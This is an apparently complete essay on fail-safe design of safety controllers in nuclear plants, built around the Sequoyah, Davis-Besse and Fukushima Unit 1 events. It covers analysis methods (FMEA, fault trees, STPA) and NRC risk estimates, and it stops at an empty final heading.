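# Fail-safe design in controllers that can wrongly switch off safety functions

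## Safety functions, triggers and the two ways a trigger can be wrong

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so pumps must keep drawing water out of it to be cooled and returned. In many plants, a valve sits in the pipe that feeds these pumps, and an automatic controller closes it when the measured pressure of the reactor's water is high. If the measurement is high but the actual pressure is normal, the valve still closes, the pumps lose their supply and the cooling stops.

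This has happened many times. On 14 May 1985, technicians at Sequoyah 1, a pressurised-water reactor (PWR) in Tennessee, were refilling instrument lines while the reactor was in cold shutdown at 144°F (62°C). Their work put about 2,000 pounds per square inch (psi) on a pressure transmitter, and its controller, set to act at 700 psi, closed a valve. Both sets of cooling equipment drew their water through that valve, so both lost suction. Operators restored the supply within 16 minutes and saw no change in the water's temperature. *Improved Reliability of Residual Heat Removal Capability in PWRs* (Chu, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 1988), a study commissioned by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the country's civil reactors, lists the event among 177 losses of this kind of cooling at American PWRs between 1976 and 1986. Mistaken closure of the same sort of valve caused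 64 of them.

The controller at Sequoyah worked as designed. It received a high reading and closed a valve as a safety measure.

Equipment is fail-safe if its failure leaves it in the state that does least harm. In old railway signals, for example, a cable held the arm up, and if the cable broke, the arm fell to "danger" and trains stopped. The position that equipment takes when it loses power or signal is its fail state, which for a valve means open, closed or unchanged. The railway signal has a good fail state because a stationary train is usually safe. Plenty of industrial equipment follows the same reasoning, which holds as long as a mistaken stop loses no more than a day's output.

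Stopping is not fail-safe when the thing that stops is what keeps the plant safe. A safety function is something that must keep working, or work on demand, to prevent serious harm, such as removing heat from a reactor core. A trigger is the condition on which a controller takes a protective action, whether an instrument measures that condition or software infers it. The action at Sequoyah was an isolation, which means closing valves to cut one part of a plant off from another. The isolation came from an interlock, which is logic that forces or forbids an action according to the state of the plant.

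### Residual heat and the system that removes it

A reactor's chain reaction is easy to stop. In many designs, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing control rods above the core. If the current stops, the rods fall into the core and end the reaction within seconds. Losing power therefore produces the safe result, as the broken cable does on the railway.

A reactor core keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. Splitting uranium leaves radioactive fragments, and their decay produces heat at a rate that no control rod or valve can change. This is called residual heat, or decay heat. Just after shutdown the core still gives off about 6% of its full power. Part of that comes from the last fissions and fades within minutes, but after a day the core may still produce as much as 1%. In the 3,293-megawatt (thermal) plant that serves as a reference case in NRC's *General Electric Advanced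 Technology Manual*, 6% is nearly 200 megawatts and 1% is about 33 megawatts, enough to boil away some 15 kilograms of water every second. This heat has to be removed, so a controller can be right to stop the cooling only for a while, or because something worse is happening.

In a PWR, pumps push water through the core at a pressure high enough to keep it liquid. In the steam generators, this hot water boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. After a shutdown, the steam generators keep removing heat until the residual heat removal (RHR) system takes over. According to NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*, this happens after about four hours, when the water is down to roughly 350°F (177°C) and 425 psi. Operators open two valves in series in a suction line from the reactor's main piping. Two pumps draw water through the line, send it through two heat exchangers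 and return it to the reactor. With both pumps and both exchangers running, the system can cool the water to 140°F (60°C) within 16 hours, and it then holds that temperature until the plant starts up again.

The RHR system's piping is weaker than the piping it connects to, so the two suction valves stay shut whenever the reactor is at power. Water at full reactor pressure could burst the weaker piping, part of which runs outside the containment building, and reactor water would then escape where no pump could recover it. Each valve therefore has two interlocks. One prevents anyone from opening the valve above 425 psi. The other, the autoclosure interlock, closes an open valve when the pressure reaches about 585 psi, though this varies by plant.

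The autoclosure interlock is meant to guarantee that two suction valves are closed when the plant is back in normal operation. NRC's *Issue 99*, an entry in the regulator's catalogue of generic safety problems, opens with a staff complaint that reviewers had misunderstood this purpose. Relief valves handle pressure surges during cooling, since the suction valves move too slowly to help. A high pressure reading is therefore a proxy for a narrower condition, in which the plant is returning to operating pressure with the suction valves left open. That condition is rare, and a real pressure rise of any kind caused only two of the 27 closures recorded through 1981.

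### Two errors

A false trigger occurs when the controller acts although the condition is absent. A missed trigger occurs when the condition is present and the controller does nothing. For the RHR suction valves the four possibilities are these:

| | Controller closes the valve | Controller leaves the valve open |
|---|---|---|
| **Pressure is high** | Correct action: the weaker piping stays protected | Missed trigger: high-pressure water can burst the weaker piping |
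| **Pressure is normal** | False trigger: the core loses its cooling | Correct inaction: cooling continues |

The closure that follows a false trigger is a spurious actuation. People in the process industry call it a spurious trip.

Missed triggers are the reason for having the interlock, and they can cause more than burst piping. In a boiling-water reactor, which makes steam in the reactor vessel itself, misaligned valves during shutdown cooling can let water drain from the vessel directly into a large pool in the containment. According to NRC Generic Issue 129, either automatic isolation of the residual heat removal (RHR) system or an operator can stop the draining. If both fail, the water covering the fuel continues to drain.

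A faulty instrument can cause the same error. At Nine Mile Point 2 on 24 April 2010, operators were draining the cavity above the reactor and planned to slow down when the gauge reached about 400 inches. The gauge stuck at 410, apparently because of static charge, and they kept draining. They also hadn't allowed for the vessel narrowing lower down. The water ended up four and a half feet lower than planned, according to the NRC. The fuel stayed covered, but radiation at the cavity's handrail rose to about 300 millirem an hour.

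How much a false trigger matters depends on what the action stops. Suppose a faulty instrument causes the control rods to drop into a reactor that is working normally. The plant sells no electricity until it restarts, and the NRC put the price of replacement power in the 1980s at $500,000 a day. But the chain reaction has stopped, which is what a designer would want when in doubt, and the plant needs the same cooling as after any other shutdown. A designer can therefore reasonably let the controller drop the rods on weak evidence.

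If the same controller operates the suction valve, a false trigger interrupts heat removal rather than output, because the plant is already shut down. Both of the wrong cells in the table now contain a hazard. A controller that closes the valve more readily will miss fewer real pressure rises but interrupt cooling more often, so closing the valve when in doubt is no longer the cautious rule.

The losses of cooling that Chu and colleagues surveyed all ended before any damage to a core. NRC has described shutdown heat removal systems as generally having two independent trains (complete sets of equipment), each quite reliable, and says other systems can stand in under many circumstances. But two trains are not independent if they share a valve, as the crew at Sequoyah found. A plant in an outage also has less in reserve than a running one. Chu and colleagues point out that most of its safety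 systems do not start automatically, and that crews may have disabled some on purpose and taken others out of service for maintenance. According to NRC, analysts who studied Grand Gulf, a boiling-water plant, found that the risk in shutdown was comparable with the risk at full power.

Many other valves create the same conflict. In a notice to plant operators, NRC observed that the emergency cooling systems of all light-water reactors, which include PWRs and boiling-water reactors, contain numerous valves that serve both core cooling and containment isolation. When such a valve fails, at least one of the two functions suffers. A false trigger can also start equipment as well as stop it. A review of operating events by NRC staff found a significant number of spurious actuations of emergency core cooling, including four at the Davis-Besse plant in 1980.

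### Where false triggers come from

The simplest source of a wrong trigger is a faulty measurement, where the controller receives a pressure reading that doesn't match the pressure anywhere in the plant. At Calvert Cliffs 1 on 22 March 1986, the reactor's water was at 210 psi. Technicians testing a new relief valve fed a signal of more than 300 psi into the pressure channel, as their work order required, and the suction valve for shutdown cooling closed. They cut the signal at once, and the pump was running again a minute after the trouble began. The test procedure included no steps for keeping the suction valve open. This false reading was deliberate, but a drifting or broken transmitter would have had the same effect.

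Faulty measurements can also hide a real condition. At North Anna 2 on 16 October 1984, a clogged valve left a level gauge showing 64 inches above the centre of the pipe when the water had dropped below the residual heat removal (RHR) suction. Both RHR pumps took in air, and the plant went two hours without residual heat removal.

At Sequoyah, by contrast, nothing in the event report suggests that the transmitter was broken. The pressure in the instrument line really was about 2,000 psi, but the reactor pressure was nowhere near that. The reading was accurate but didn't indicate the condition the designers had in mind. This kind of error is harder to deal with than a broken transmitter, because a second transmitter on the same line would have given the same reading.

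A version of the problem occurred at Arkansas Nuclear One 2 on 29 August 1984, this time with people reading the instrument. Operators were following the water level in a temporary gauge that was open to the air at the top. A nitrogen purge had slightly pressurised the reactor's piping, so the water stood higher in the gauge than in the pipe. The gauge showed its own level correctly, but the operators relied on it to judge the level in the pipe and drained too far. The cooling pump began to falter, and the water warmed from about 140°F to 205°F (60°C to 96°C) before they restored cooling.

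Loss of power or data can also produce the same signal as the condition a trigger is meant to detect. In the Westinghouse design, as NRC explains, the relays close the valve when they lose current. High pressure cuts the current, but so does a blown fuse or a dead instrument supply, so any of the three closes the valve.

At the Summer 1 plant in South Carolina, valves in the residual heat removal (RHR) system closed wrongly three times in October 1984. On the 2nd, a technician working from drawings that contained errors pulled two fuses, heard a relay operate and put them straight back, but the valves had already begun to close. Later that day, a technician was disconnecting leads on another cabinet to avoid a repeat when a defective fuse holder interrupted the power and isolated the cooling again. On the 18th, someone made a mistake during a modification and cut the power supply to an instrument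 panel. This closed a valve in the only available RHR train, as the other was out for maintenance. The water warmed from 110°F to 130°F (43°C to 54°C) in the 25 minutes before operators restored the train. At Catawba 1 in August 1986, a technician's hand slipped as he fitted a screw, causing a short circuit that blew a fuse and closed the suction valves of both RHR trains.

These sources need different remedies. Better instruments help against faulty measurements but do little when a working instrument is measuring the wrong thing. In that case, the controller needs other evidence about the state of the plant. When a controller treats a dead circuit as high pressure, the fault lies in the choice of fail state, so a more accurate pressure gauge would not have kept the valves open at Summer.

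A designer or assessor can therefore start by listing every command that can stop a safety function, including commands added as protection. The next step is to decide what each piece of equipment does when it loses power or signal, and then to set the threshold for acting and the number of separate measurements that must agree. Shared software needs its own check because one fault in it can send the same wrong command to several valves at once. They can judge whether the automatic action is worth keeping only after these steps. If it stays, people need a way to notice a wrong shutdown and reverse it in time. These steps assume that a fixed rule recognises the condition. A model trained on data can recognise it instead, and an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions through tools or control outputs, can have the authority to act. Either can raise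 a false trigger or miss a real one, so the same work has to start again from the list of commands.

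## Finding every command that can stop a safety function

It works better to start with the safety functions than with a list of controllers, which doesn't show which commands matter. For each function, an assessor writes down the plant states in which it must work and everything it needs: a source of water, an open pipe, a pump, whatever drives the pump, and power for the valves. Next to each item, the assessor lists every command that can take it away, then asks in which plant states that command would do harm and whether anyone could reverse it in time. For a reactor in cold shutdown, the assessor will find the autoclosure interlock almost at once, but other commands are harder to find.

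An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shows how much the list of commands has to include. On 9 June 1985, one control system cut off the main supply of cooling water and then the backup supply, with less than six minutes between the two commands.

Davis-Besse is a PWR, and its two steam generators can remove the core's heat only while they hold water. Two main feedwater pumps supply that water, and two auxiliary feedwater pumps take over if the main ones stop. In 1985, steam from the generators drove all four pumps. A small electric startup pump could also feed the generators.

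If a steam pipe breaks, a generator can blow its steam into the containment building. Pumping more water into that generator keeps the steam coming, so the Steam and Feedwater Rupture Control System (SFRCS) stops the flow to a broken generator and diverts it to the intact one. The SFRCS also starts the auxiliary pumps when the water in a generator runs low. The same controller could therefore start the backup cooling or shut it off, depending on the signal it received. NRC's *Loss of Main and Auxiliary Feedwater Event at the Davis-Besse Plant* (1985), the report of the team that investigated the event, gives enough detail to draw up a list of its commands:

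| SFRCS command | Purpose | What it can take away | When that does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close both main steam isolation valves | Stop steam escaping through a broken pipe | Steam for the main feedwater pumps | No pipe has broken and the auxiliary pumps aren't running |
| Close the main feedwater and startup valves | Stop water feeding a break | Main feedwater and the electric pump's flow | Auxiliary feedwater has failed |
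| Close the auxiliary feedwater valve to one generator | Stop water feeding a broken generator | Auxiliary feedwater to that generator | That generator is intact and the other has no supply |
| Switch an auxiliary pump to steam from the other generator | Keep the pump running when its own generator loses pressure | The pump's usual steam supply | Water has collected in the other steam pipe |

The main steam valves don't belong to the feedwater system, so a search confined to feedwater valves would miss the command that cut off the main supply. A search of the safety analysis report could have missed another command, because the report's description of the SFRCS left out the closing and reopening of the auxiliary feedwater valves, although the design included both. An assessor should therefore work from wiring diagrams and valve lists, and use written descriptions only as a check.

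The list must also include the commands that people give. Until January 1985, operators at Davis-Besse could start the electric feedwater pump with one switch. Its piping ran through the auxiliary pump rooms, and the plant's owner, Toledo Edison, had found that nobody had analysed how a break in that piping would affect those rooms. To protect the two auxiliary pumps, staff closed four valves and removed the electric pump's fuses, which disabled the only feedwater pump that didn't need steam.

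Some commands do harm only in particular plant states. During a controlled cooldown, operators deliberately lower the pressure in the steam generators below the point where this kind of isolation logic shuts off auxiliary feedwater. Procedures tell them to block the logic first. The NRC pointed out in a later review of such designs that if operators forget to do this, the logic isolates both trains of auxiliary feedwater.

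The same questions apply to any proposed protection. A relief valve on the reactor's piping stuck open during the Davis-Besse event, and NRC staff considered making the block valve in the same line close automatically. They noted that a false signal could shut the block valve when operators needed the relief valve open. They dropped the idea because they judged that the available indicators and earlier safety reviews made automatic closure unnecessary.

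### How Davis-Besse lost both supplies

At 1:35 a.m., with the plant at 90% power, one main feedwater pump ran too fast and tripped. The reactor shut down automatically 30 seconds later. One second after that, an SFRCS channel registered low water in a steam generator, and both main steam isolation valves began to close. The signal cleared within three seconds, but the valves still closed. The second main pump ran for about four and a half minutes on the steam left in the pipes.

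Toledo Edison suspected that the SFRCS level instruments had registered a pressure wave as a drop in water level. When a turbine's stop valves slam shut, a wave travels back through the steam pipes to the steam generators. The company had recently replaced other transmitters on the same sensing lines, and the old ones contained bellows that probably absorbed some of the wave. In the five months after the change, the SFRCS had twice tripped partially on a false low level, which it had never done before. Nobody had confirmed the company's explanation when the NRC team reported in July.

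The crew saw that the valves had closed, but no alarm showed why, and reopening them normally takes at least half an hour. Water in both generators was falling towards the level at which the SFRCS would start the auxiliary pumps. Operators at the plant learned to trip a safety system by hand when they saw an automatic trip coming, so one of them asked permission and went to the panel. He meant to press the fourth pair of buttons from the top, for low water, but pressed the top pair, for low steam pressure.

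The SFRCS had begun starting the first auxiliary pump four seconds earlier, but the low-pressure signal took priority. Each of its two channels now had a signal indicating that its own generator had ruptured and the other was intact. Each channel shut the auxiliary feedwater valve to its own generator, so neither generator could receive water. The channels also switched the pumps to steam from the opposite generators, and both pumps tripped on overspeed within 40 seconds. Toledo Edison's main explanation was that steam had condensed in the long crossover pipes and the water had reached the turbines. Nobody had ever tested the pumps with steam from those pipes alone.

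The shift supervisor noticed the mistake and corrected it about a minute later. The auxiliary feedwater valves should then have reopened automatically, but they stayed shut, and operators couldn't open them from the control room either. On this kind of valve, a torque switch stops the motor if it has to push too hard. A bypass disables the switch at the start of the opening stroke, when the pressure difference across the valve makes it hardest to move, but the bypass ended too early on both valves.

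This fault had gone unnoticed because Toledo Edison had specified the valves' safety function as closing only, and nobody had tested them with high pressure on one side. There had been a warning in March 1984, when one of the two valves closed and wouldn't reopen until operators cranked it open by hand. Engineers changed the setting for closing, tested the valve without a pressure difference and returned it to service.

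In 1985, operators again had to open the valves by hand, which meant running through the plant with keys. These are the recovery times, counted from the moment the operator pressed the wrong buttons:

| Minutes and seconds | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 0:52 | Supervisor resets the SFRCS |
| About 3:00 | Staff set off for the valves and pumps |
| 6:40 | First auxiliary feedwater valve opens |
| 8:20 | Second auxiliary feedwater valve opens |
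| 10:22 | Electric pump sends water to one generator |
| 12:14 | One auxiliary pump delivers significant flow |
| 13:38 | The other auxiliary pump delivers significant flow |

The steam generators went without feedwater for nearly 12 minutes and essentially boiled dry. The reactor's water reached an average of 592°F (311°C), about 42°F above its normal temperature after a shutdown, before the returning feedwater cooled it. The event caused no major damage and no abnormal release of radioactivity.

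Skill and luck both helped. The assistant shift supervisor got the electric pump ready in about four minutes, a job that had taken others 15 to 20 minutes in walk-throughs. Two operators struggled to restart the auxiliary pumps, which neither had done before, until a more experienced colleague arrived and used a valve wrench.

The plant had one more way to cool the core, called feed-and-bleed. Operators pump water into the reactor and let hot water out through the relief valve, which releases radioactive coolant inside the containment building. The emergency procedure called for this once both generators were dry, but the instruments didn't clearly show that they were. The supervisor also expected feedwater to return soon and was reluctant to take such a drastic step. NRC's *Davis-Besse Loss of All Feedwater* (2008), a chapter in a training manual, cites a calculated probability of 4.68 ×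 10⁻³, or about one in 200, for the most likely path from this event to core damage, a path on which feed-and-bleed also fails.

### Starting from a broken part

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through a system part by part and lists the ways each part can fail, what each failure does to the system and how anyone would notice it. An entry for one of the Davis-Besse valves might read "sticks shut; no auxiliary feedwater to generator 1; generator 2 still available".

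FMEA is good at finding single faults. From an entry for a level transmitter that reads low, the analyst would trace the effects to the main steam valves closing and then to the loss of the main pumps. FMEA is less effective for faults that occur together. Each valve's entry looks tolerable because the other generator is still available, and the entry doesn't show that both valves have the same badly set switch.

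The method also depends on what the designer wrote about each part's purpose. The Davis-Besse specification listed closing as the valves' only safety function, so an analyst filling in a worksheet from it would have had no reason to count "won't reopen" as a failure. The worksheet may also omit a wrong command that is carried out correctly, because a valve that closes on command hasn't failed.

### Starting from a chosen accident

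A fault tree begins with a bad event, such as "no feedwater reaches either generator", and works back to its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. The analyst then looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that would produce the event.

One path to losing auxiliary feedwater has three parts. The SFRCS wrongly isolates both generators (I), neither valve reopens on command (R), and nobody opens a valve by hand in time (H). Its probability is

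P(I) × P(R given I) × P(H given I and R).

The word "given" matters because causes that look separate may share an origin. NRC's *Issue 122*, a review of the safety questions that the event raised, shows how much. It put the chance that the controls of a motor-driven valve fail at 6.4 × 10⁻³ per demand. If two such valves failed independently, the chance of losing both would be the square of that, about 4 × 10⁻⁵. But the same crews maintain both valves, and NRC assumed that 8.7% of failures came from a wrong switch setting that would affect both, which raises the chance to 5.6 × 10⁻⁴. For a design flaw like the one at Davis-Besse, it used 0.33. The probability at the same place in the tree can therefore vary by a factor of about 8,000, depending on what the analyst knows about the valves.

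Fault trees handle combinations of events well, but only events that someone has thought to include. An analyst can add "operator presses the wrong buttons", but nothing in the method prompts them to. The NRC observed that the fault trees in plant risk studies don't normally model spurious trips or trips that operators can readily reset. In its training chapter, it adds that plant staff usually criticise the assumption of multiple failures as incredible, and cites Davis-Besse as a dramatic counterexample.

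### Starting from the command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, takes the commands themselves as its starting point. The analyst first names the losses to avoid and the plant conditions that could lead to them. The next step is to draw the control loops, showing who or what commands each piece of equipment and what information comes back. The analyst then asks how each command could become an unsafe control action, meaning a command that leads to a hazard. There are four types, shown here for the command that closes an auxiliary feedwater valve:

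| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that the plant needs | A steam pipe breaks, the valve stays open, and water keeps boiling off into the containment |
| The controller gives a command that does harm | Both generators are intact and the valves to both close |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A valve closes before the logic has established which generator has ruptured |
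| The command lasts too long or ends too soon | The intact generator regains pressure but its valve stays shut |

The last step is to work out why a controller would do any of these things. A part may be broken, but a controller can also give a harmful command when its logic is sound and the valves work, because its information about the plant is wrong. STPA calls this information the controller's process model. It may be only the positions of a few contacts in a relay cabinet, and for an operator it is what the person believes is happening.

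Davis-Besse had two controllers, one above the other. The lower one, the SFRCS, received measurements of water level, steam pressure and feedwater flow, and moved valves to change the flow of water and steam. The instruments then measured the result. The crew, the upper controller, watched gauges and alarms and could signal the SFRCS through five pairs of buttons. Each button entered a diagnosis, such as low pressure in generator 1, and the SFRCS then selected the valves to move, so the crew had no button that simply started auxiliary feedwater.

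The unsafe control action is that the SFRCS shuts the auxiliary feedwater valves to both generators when main feedwater is lost and neither generator has ruptured. The system acted as if both had ruptured. The operator was also mistaken, because he believed he had just started the auxiliary feedwater. He walked back to its controls expecting to see the pumps deliver water, and found his mistake only after both pumps had tripped.

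The panel made this mistake easy. To isolate one generator after a real break, an operator had to press two diagonally opposite buttons. Pressing two side by side, the natural choice, isolated both generators. Toledo Edison was considering a layout in which the side-by-side pair would isolate only one. The NRC team concluded that this layout would have left the other generator available to cool the reactor.

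Logic that never isolates both generators on a low-pressure signal would give stronger protection than a better panel. This constraint would hold whichever buttons an operator pressed, and even if the pressure instruments gave false readings.

A real break can lower the pressure in both generators at first. In the Davis-Besse design, the SFRCS would then shut both auxiliary feedwater valves along with the main steam valves. Once the main steam valves had closed, the intact generator would regain pressure and its auxiliary valve would reopen. The design therefore allowed both generators to be isolated briefly and relied on the intact generator's valve reopening, although a single failure could keep that valve shut.

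A designer could keep this sequence and make the reopening far more reliable, or delay isolation until the logic has identified which generator has ruptured. Delaying seems better because water that reaches a ruptured generator in most cases keeps removing heat from the core, although it also adds to the pressure in the containment and can cool the reactor too far. According to NRC's later review, the logic in many plants already had provisions against isolating more than one generator, so this constraint is practical.

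STPA has gaps too. It gives no probabilities, so a long list of unsafe control actions is left unranked. It also depends on how the control loop is drawn, and an analyst who relied on the safety analysis report would have left out the SFRCS's connection to the auxiliary feedwater valves. STPA leads analysts to ask what happens if a valve receives a command and doesn't move, but finding the badly set bypass or the water in the crossover pipes takes the kind of knowledge about parts that goes into an FMEA.

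Any of the three methods can be made to seem effective on an accident whose course is already known, so findings made beforehand are better evidence. In January 1985, Toledo Edison told NRC that the SFRCS buttons were among the main items that needed better human engineering. Its analysis had postulated an operator error with the same result as the one in June, and the company gave the problem high safety significance. The redesign was due by the end of a refuelling outage in late 1986. A study of how people gave commands had therefore found the hazard five months before the accident. Tests of the valves had missed the fault that kept them shut.

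This suggests using STPA to list the commands, fault trees to find the combinations that matter and estimate their likelihood, and FMEA to check the parts that recovery depends on. Some later methods merge these steps. For example, redundancy-guided analysis combines STPA with fault trees for digital systems.

### NRC's estimates and what it decided

In Issue 122, NRC tried to work out how often a wrong isolation might lead to a core melt. Davis-Besse had been operating for eight years and had lost main feedwater about 0.67 times a year, so its auxiliary system had faced about five real demands. A spurious isolation had occurred in one of them, which gives a rate of 20%. For other plants NRC used 5%, reasoning that their control panels differed and that their crews had heard about the event. The full calculation needed these inputs:

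| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious isolation of both generators | 5% per demand | Assumed minimum for other plants |
| Neither valve reopens on command | 33% | Five tests at full pressure difference |
| Nobody opens a valve by hand in time | 10% | Judgement |
| Share of the problem that a fix removes | 90% | Assumption |
| Lasting loss of main feedwater | 0.64 a year | Risk study of the Oconee 3 plant |
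| Feed-and-bleed fails | 1.5% | The same risk study |

Multiplying the first three gives 5% × 33% × 10% = 1.7 × 10⁻³, the chance per demand of losing auxiliary feedwater this way. A 90% effective fix would remove about 1.5 × 10⁻³ of that. Multiplying by 0.64 a year and by 1.5% gives about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ core melts a year, or one in roughly 67,000 years, for one plant with the faulty valve design.

The 33% is based on very little test data. One Davis-Besse valve failed both of its tests at full pressure difference, and the other failed one of three. NRC expected core damage after about 30 minutes, which left 24 minutes from the wrong isolation, and the two valves took an average of 7.5 minutes to open. That margin alone would suggest a failure rate of 1% or 2%, but NRC deliberately raised it to 10% because it thought that the crew had performed unusually well and that another might not.

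The 1.5% figure for feed-and-bleed is the most doubtful. NRC called this figure possibly optimistic after seeing how reluctant the Davis-Besse supervisor was to use feed-and-bleed, and elsewhere in the same review it judged 10% more reasonable. That change alone would raise the result to about 10⁻⁴ a year. The calculation still shows which inputs matter, but its result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

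The NRC gave high priority to both the valves that wouldn't reopen and the logic that had closed them. It made both problems part of Issue 124, a wider project on the reliability of auxiliary feedwater systems, which included evaluations of plants with only two trains.

Issue 125 took up the more basic matter of whether automatic isolation of auxiliary feedwater was worth having. The proposal was to disconnect the valves from the automatic logic and let operators close them from the control room after confirming a break. NRC's first estimate, in 1986, strongly favoured this. It counted three ways in which the automatic isolation could lead to a core melt:

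| Cause of the unwanted isolation | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| Both channels actuate spontaneously | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Pressure falls during some other disturbance | 8.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Operators forget to block the logic during a cooldown | 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

Together these come to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. NRC compared this with the core melts that would follow if a feedwater pipe broke and operators failed to isolate it by hand, which it estimated at 1.8 × 10⁻⁸. On these figures, the automatic isolation would cause nearly a thousand times as many core melts as it would prevent. In the largest of the three entries, the pressure is low although no pipe has broken. NRC described the isolation in that case as "working as designed (but not as intended)". In STPA terms, this is an unsafe control action with no part broken.

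Much of this estimate was guesswork. NRC had no direct data on spontaneous actuations, so it borrowed rates from other systems, and it assumed a 1% chance that operators would fail to restore the flow. In 1988, NRC published a fuller analysis that put the benefit of removing the isolation at about 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, some 170 times lower than the first figure. The analysis also found that removal would probably increase the risk at some plants, particularly those with nothing to restrict the flow from their auxiliary pumps. NRC therefore imposed no new requirements, but left plant owners free to propose removing the isolation based on their own designs.

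## Choosing what happens when power or signal is lost

A safety function can also stop without any command, because a valve or pump goes to some state when it loses power or signal. The list of commands therefore needs a column for each piece of equipment's fail state. A designer should choose that state separately for a dead instrument, a loss of power to the logic that reads it, and a loss of whatever moves the valve. The instrument, logic and valve often draw on different electrical panels, which may fail at different times.

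Many valves use compressed air working against a spring. If the air holds the valve open, the spring closes it when the air fails, and the valve is called fail-closed. If the spring works the other way round, the valve is fail-open. A motor-driven valve usually has no spring, so it stays where it is when the current stops, which engineers call fail-as-is.

| Fail state | Suits | Does harm when |
|---|---|---|
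| Fail-open | Cooling water, pressure relief | The open line lets something dangerous escape |
| Fail-closed | Fuel, chemical feeds, lines that could drain a vessel | The line carries cooling or relieves pressure |
| Fail-as-is | Lines where a sudden move either way does harm | Conditions change and nobody can move the valve |

An electric pump stops when it loses power, but if it loses only its signal, the designer can choose whether it stops or keeps running at its last setting. Switching off a controller, or an AI agent that does a controller's job, also cuts the signal, so someone has to decide in advance what the equipment will do when that happens.

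### De-energise-to-trip and energise-to-trip

In a de-energise-to-trip design, current flows all the time, and the protective action starts when the current stops. A broken wire, a blown fuse or a flat battery therefore triggers the action, which reveals the fault at once and keeps the plant from running for long without protection. The disadvantage is that these faults can trigger the action when it isn't needed, as happened at Summer, where pulling two fuses stopped the cooling.

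In an energise-to-trip design, the controller must supply current to act. A blown fuse then leaves the safety function running, but it also disables the protection, and nobody may notice until it is needed. Designers can reduce this risk by running a current too weak to cause the action through the wire and sounding an alarm if that current stops. The circuit also needs a backup power supply and regular tests. Systems that flood a room with gas to put out a fire often use an energise-to-trip design because a false discharge can kill people inside.

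A simple calculation shows when each design is better. Suppose that a detector for pipe breaks loses power. If the valve stays open, the danger is that the pipe breaks before anyone repairs the detector. For a break rate λ and a repair time T, the chance of that is roughly λT. If the valve closes, the danger is that all other cooling fails before anyone reopens it, with a chance q. If both outcomes are equally bad, closing is better when

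λT > q.

This example uses made-up values of one break in 10,000 years for λ and one in 100,000 for q. If the detector stays dead unnoticed for a year, λT is 10⁻⁴, and closing the valve is ten times safer than leaving it open. If an alarm leads to a repair within a day, λT falls to about 3 × 10⁻⁷, and leaving the valve open is nearly 40 times safer. If the same power failure has also disabled the rest of the cooling, q is close to 1, and closing the valve is not justified at any realistic break rate.

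### The isolation condensers at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1

Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi, a Japanese plant owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was a boiling-water reactor with two isolation condensers, A and B, which could cool the core without pumps. In each condenser, a pipe carried steam from the reactor to tubes inside a tank of about 100 cubic metres of water. The steam condensed and ran back to the reactor, while the tank water boiled off into the open air. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (2011), a chapter of the interim report by the Japanese government's investigation committee, reports that the condensers could run for about six hours without a refill.

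The pipes carried reactor steam out of the containment, so each condenser had four motor-driven isolation valves. The steam pipe and the return pipe each had one valve inside the containment and one outside. The outer valves ran on direct current (DC). The inner ones ran on alternating current (AC), because AC motors better withstand the heat and pressure that designers had to allow for inside the containment. Operators left three of the valves open and used only the outer return valve to start and stop a condenser.

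Sensors detected a broken pipe by comparing the pressure on the outside and inside of a bend. A break would increase the flow of steam, and with it the pressure difference. If the difference became too large, a switch opened and cut a direct current, which triggered a command to close all four valves. A flooded panel could cut the same current. The detector was therefore de-energise-to-trip, but the valves were fail-as-is because their motors needed power to close them.

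*Analysis of the TEPCO Fukushima Daiichi NPS Accident* (2014), by Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority, reports that detection, control logic and the outer valves' motors each had a separate DC distribution panel. It also reports that if the control logic of either of the two condensers lost power, the valves of both received the command to close.

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake at 14:46 shut down the reactor and cut the outside power. The power loss closed the main steam isolation valves, which separate the reactor from its turbine. The US National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) explains that closing these valves limits the potential loss of coolant and release of radioactivity. It also removed the reactor's usual way of losing heat, so pressure rose. At 14:52, both isolation condensers started automatically to remove the heat instead.

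The condensers were on course to cool the reactor faster than the permitted 55°C an hour, so operators stopped both at 15:03. They then used only condenser A, opening and closing its outer return valve to control the pressure. They last closed the valve at 15:34. The tsunami flooded the site within minutes, and by about 15:37 Unit 1 had lost its AC and DC power.

The control panel went dark, so the operators couldn't see the valve positions, and they couldn't remember whether they had left the return valve open. None of the Unit 1 crew had operated an isolation condenser before that day, and nobody in the control room or the emergency centres realised that the loss of power might have closed the valves.

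A water-level gauge started working again at 16:42 and showed the level falling until the reading dropped off the bottom of the scale 14 minutes later. The crew began to suspect the condenser and prepared a diesel fire pump. Operators then went to check the water in the condenser's tank, but turned back at the reactor building at about 17:50 because their radiation meter had gone off its scale. The government committee thought it highly possible that the water no longer covered the whole core by then.

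At 18:18, the operators noticed that two green lamps on the panel were lit, possibly because some soaked batteries had dried out. The lamps showed that both outer valves of condenser A were closed. The steam valve should have been open, so the operators suspected that the fail-safe logic had closed it. They opened both valves from the panel, hoping the inner valves, whose lamps were still dark, were at least slightly open.

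From an emergency exit, they saw a little steam above the reactor building, and soon afterwards none. They couldn't see the condenser's exhaust vents from there. They worried that the tank was low on water and that hot steam might therefore break the tubes and escape into the air, so they closed the return valve again at 18:25. But the tank had plenty of water. It was still 65% full that October, though nobody had refilled it.

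Staff at the site's emergency centre didn't learn that the valve had been closed and still believed the condenser was cooling the core. After checking that the tank could go hours without a refill, the crew reopened the valve at about 21:30. They heard steam, but the sound soon stopped.

### What the closing logic changed

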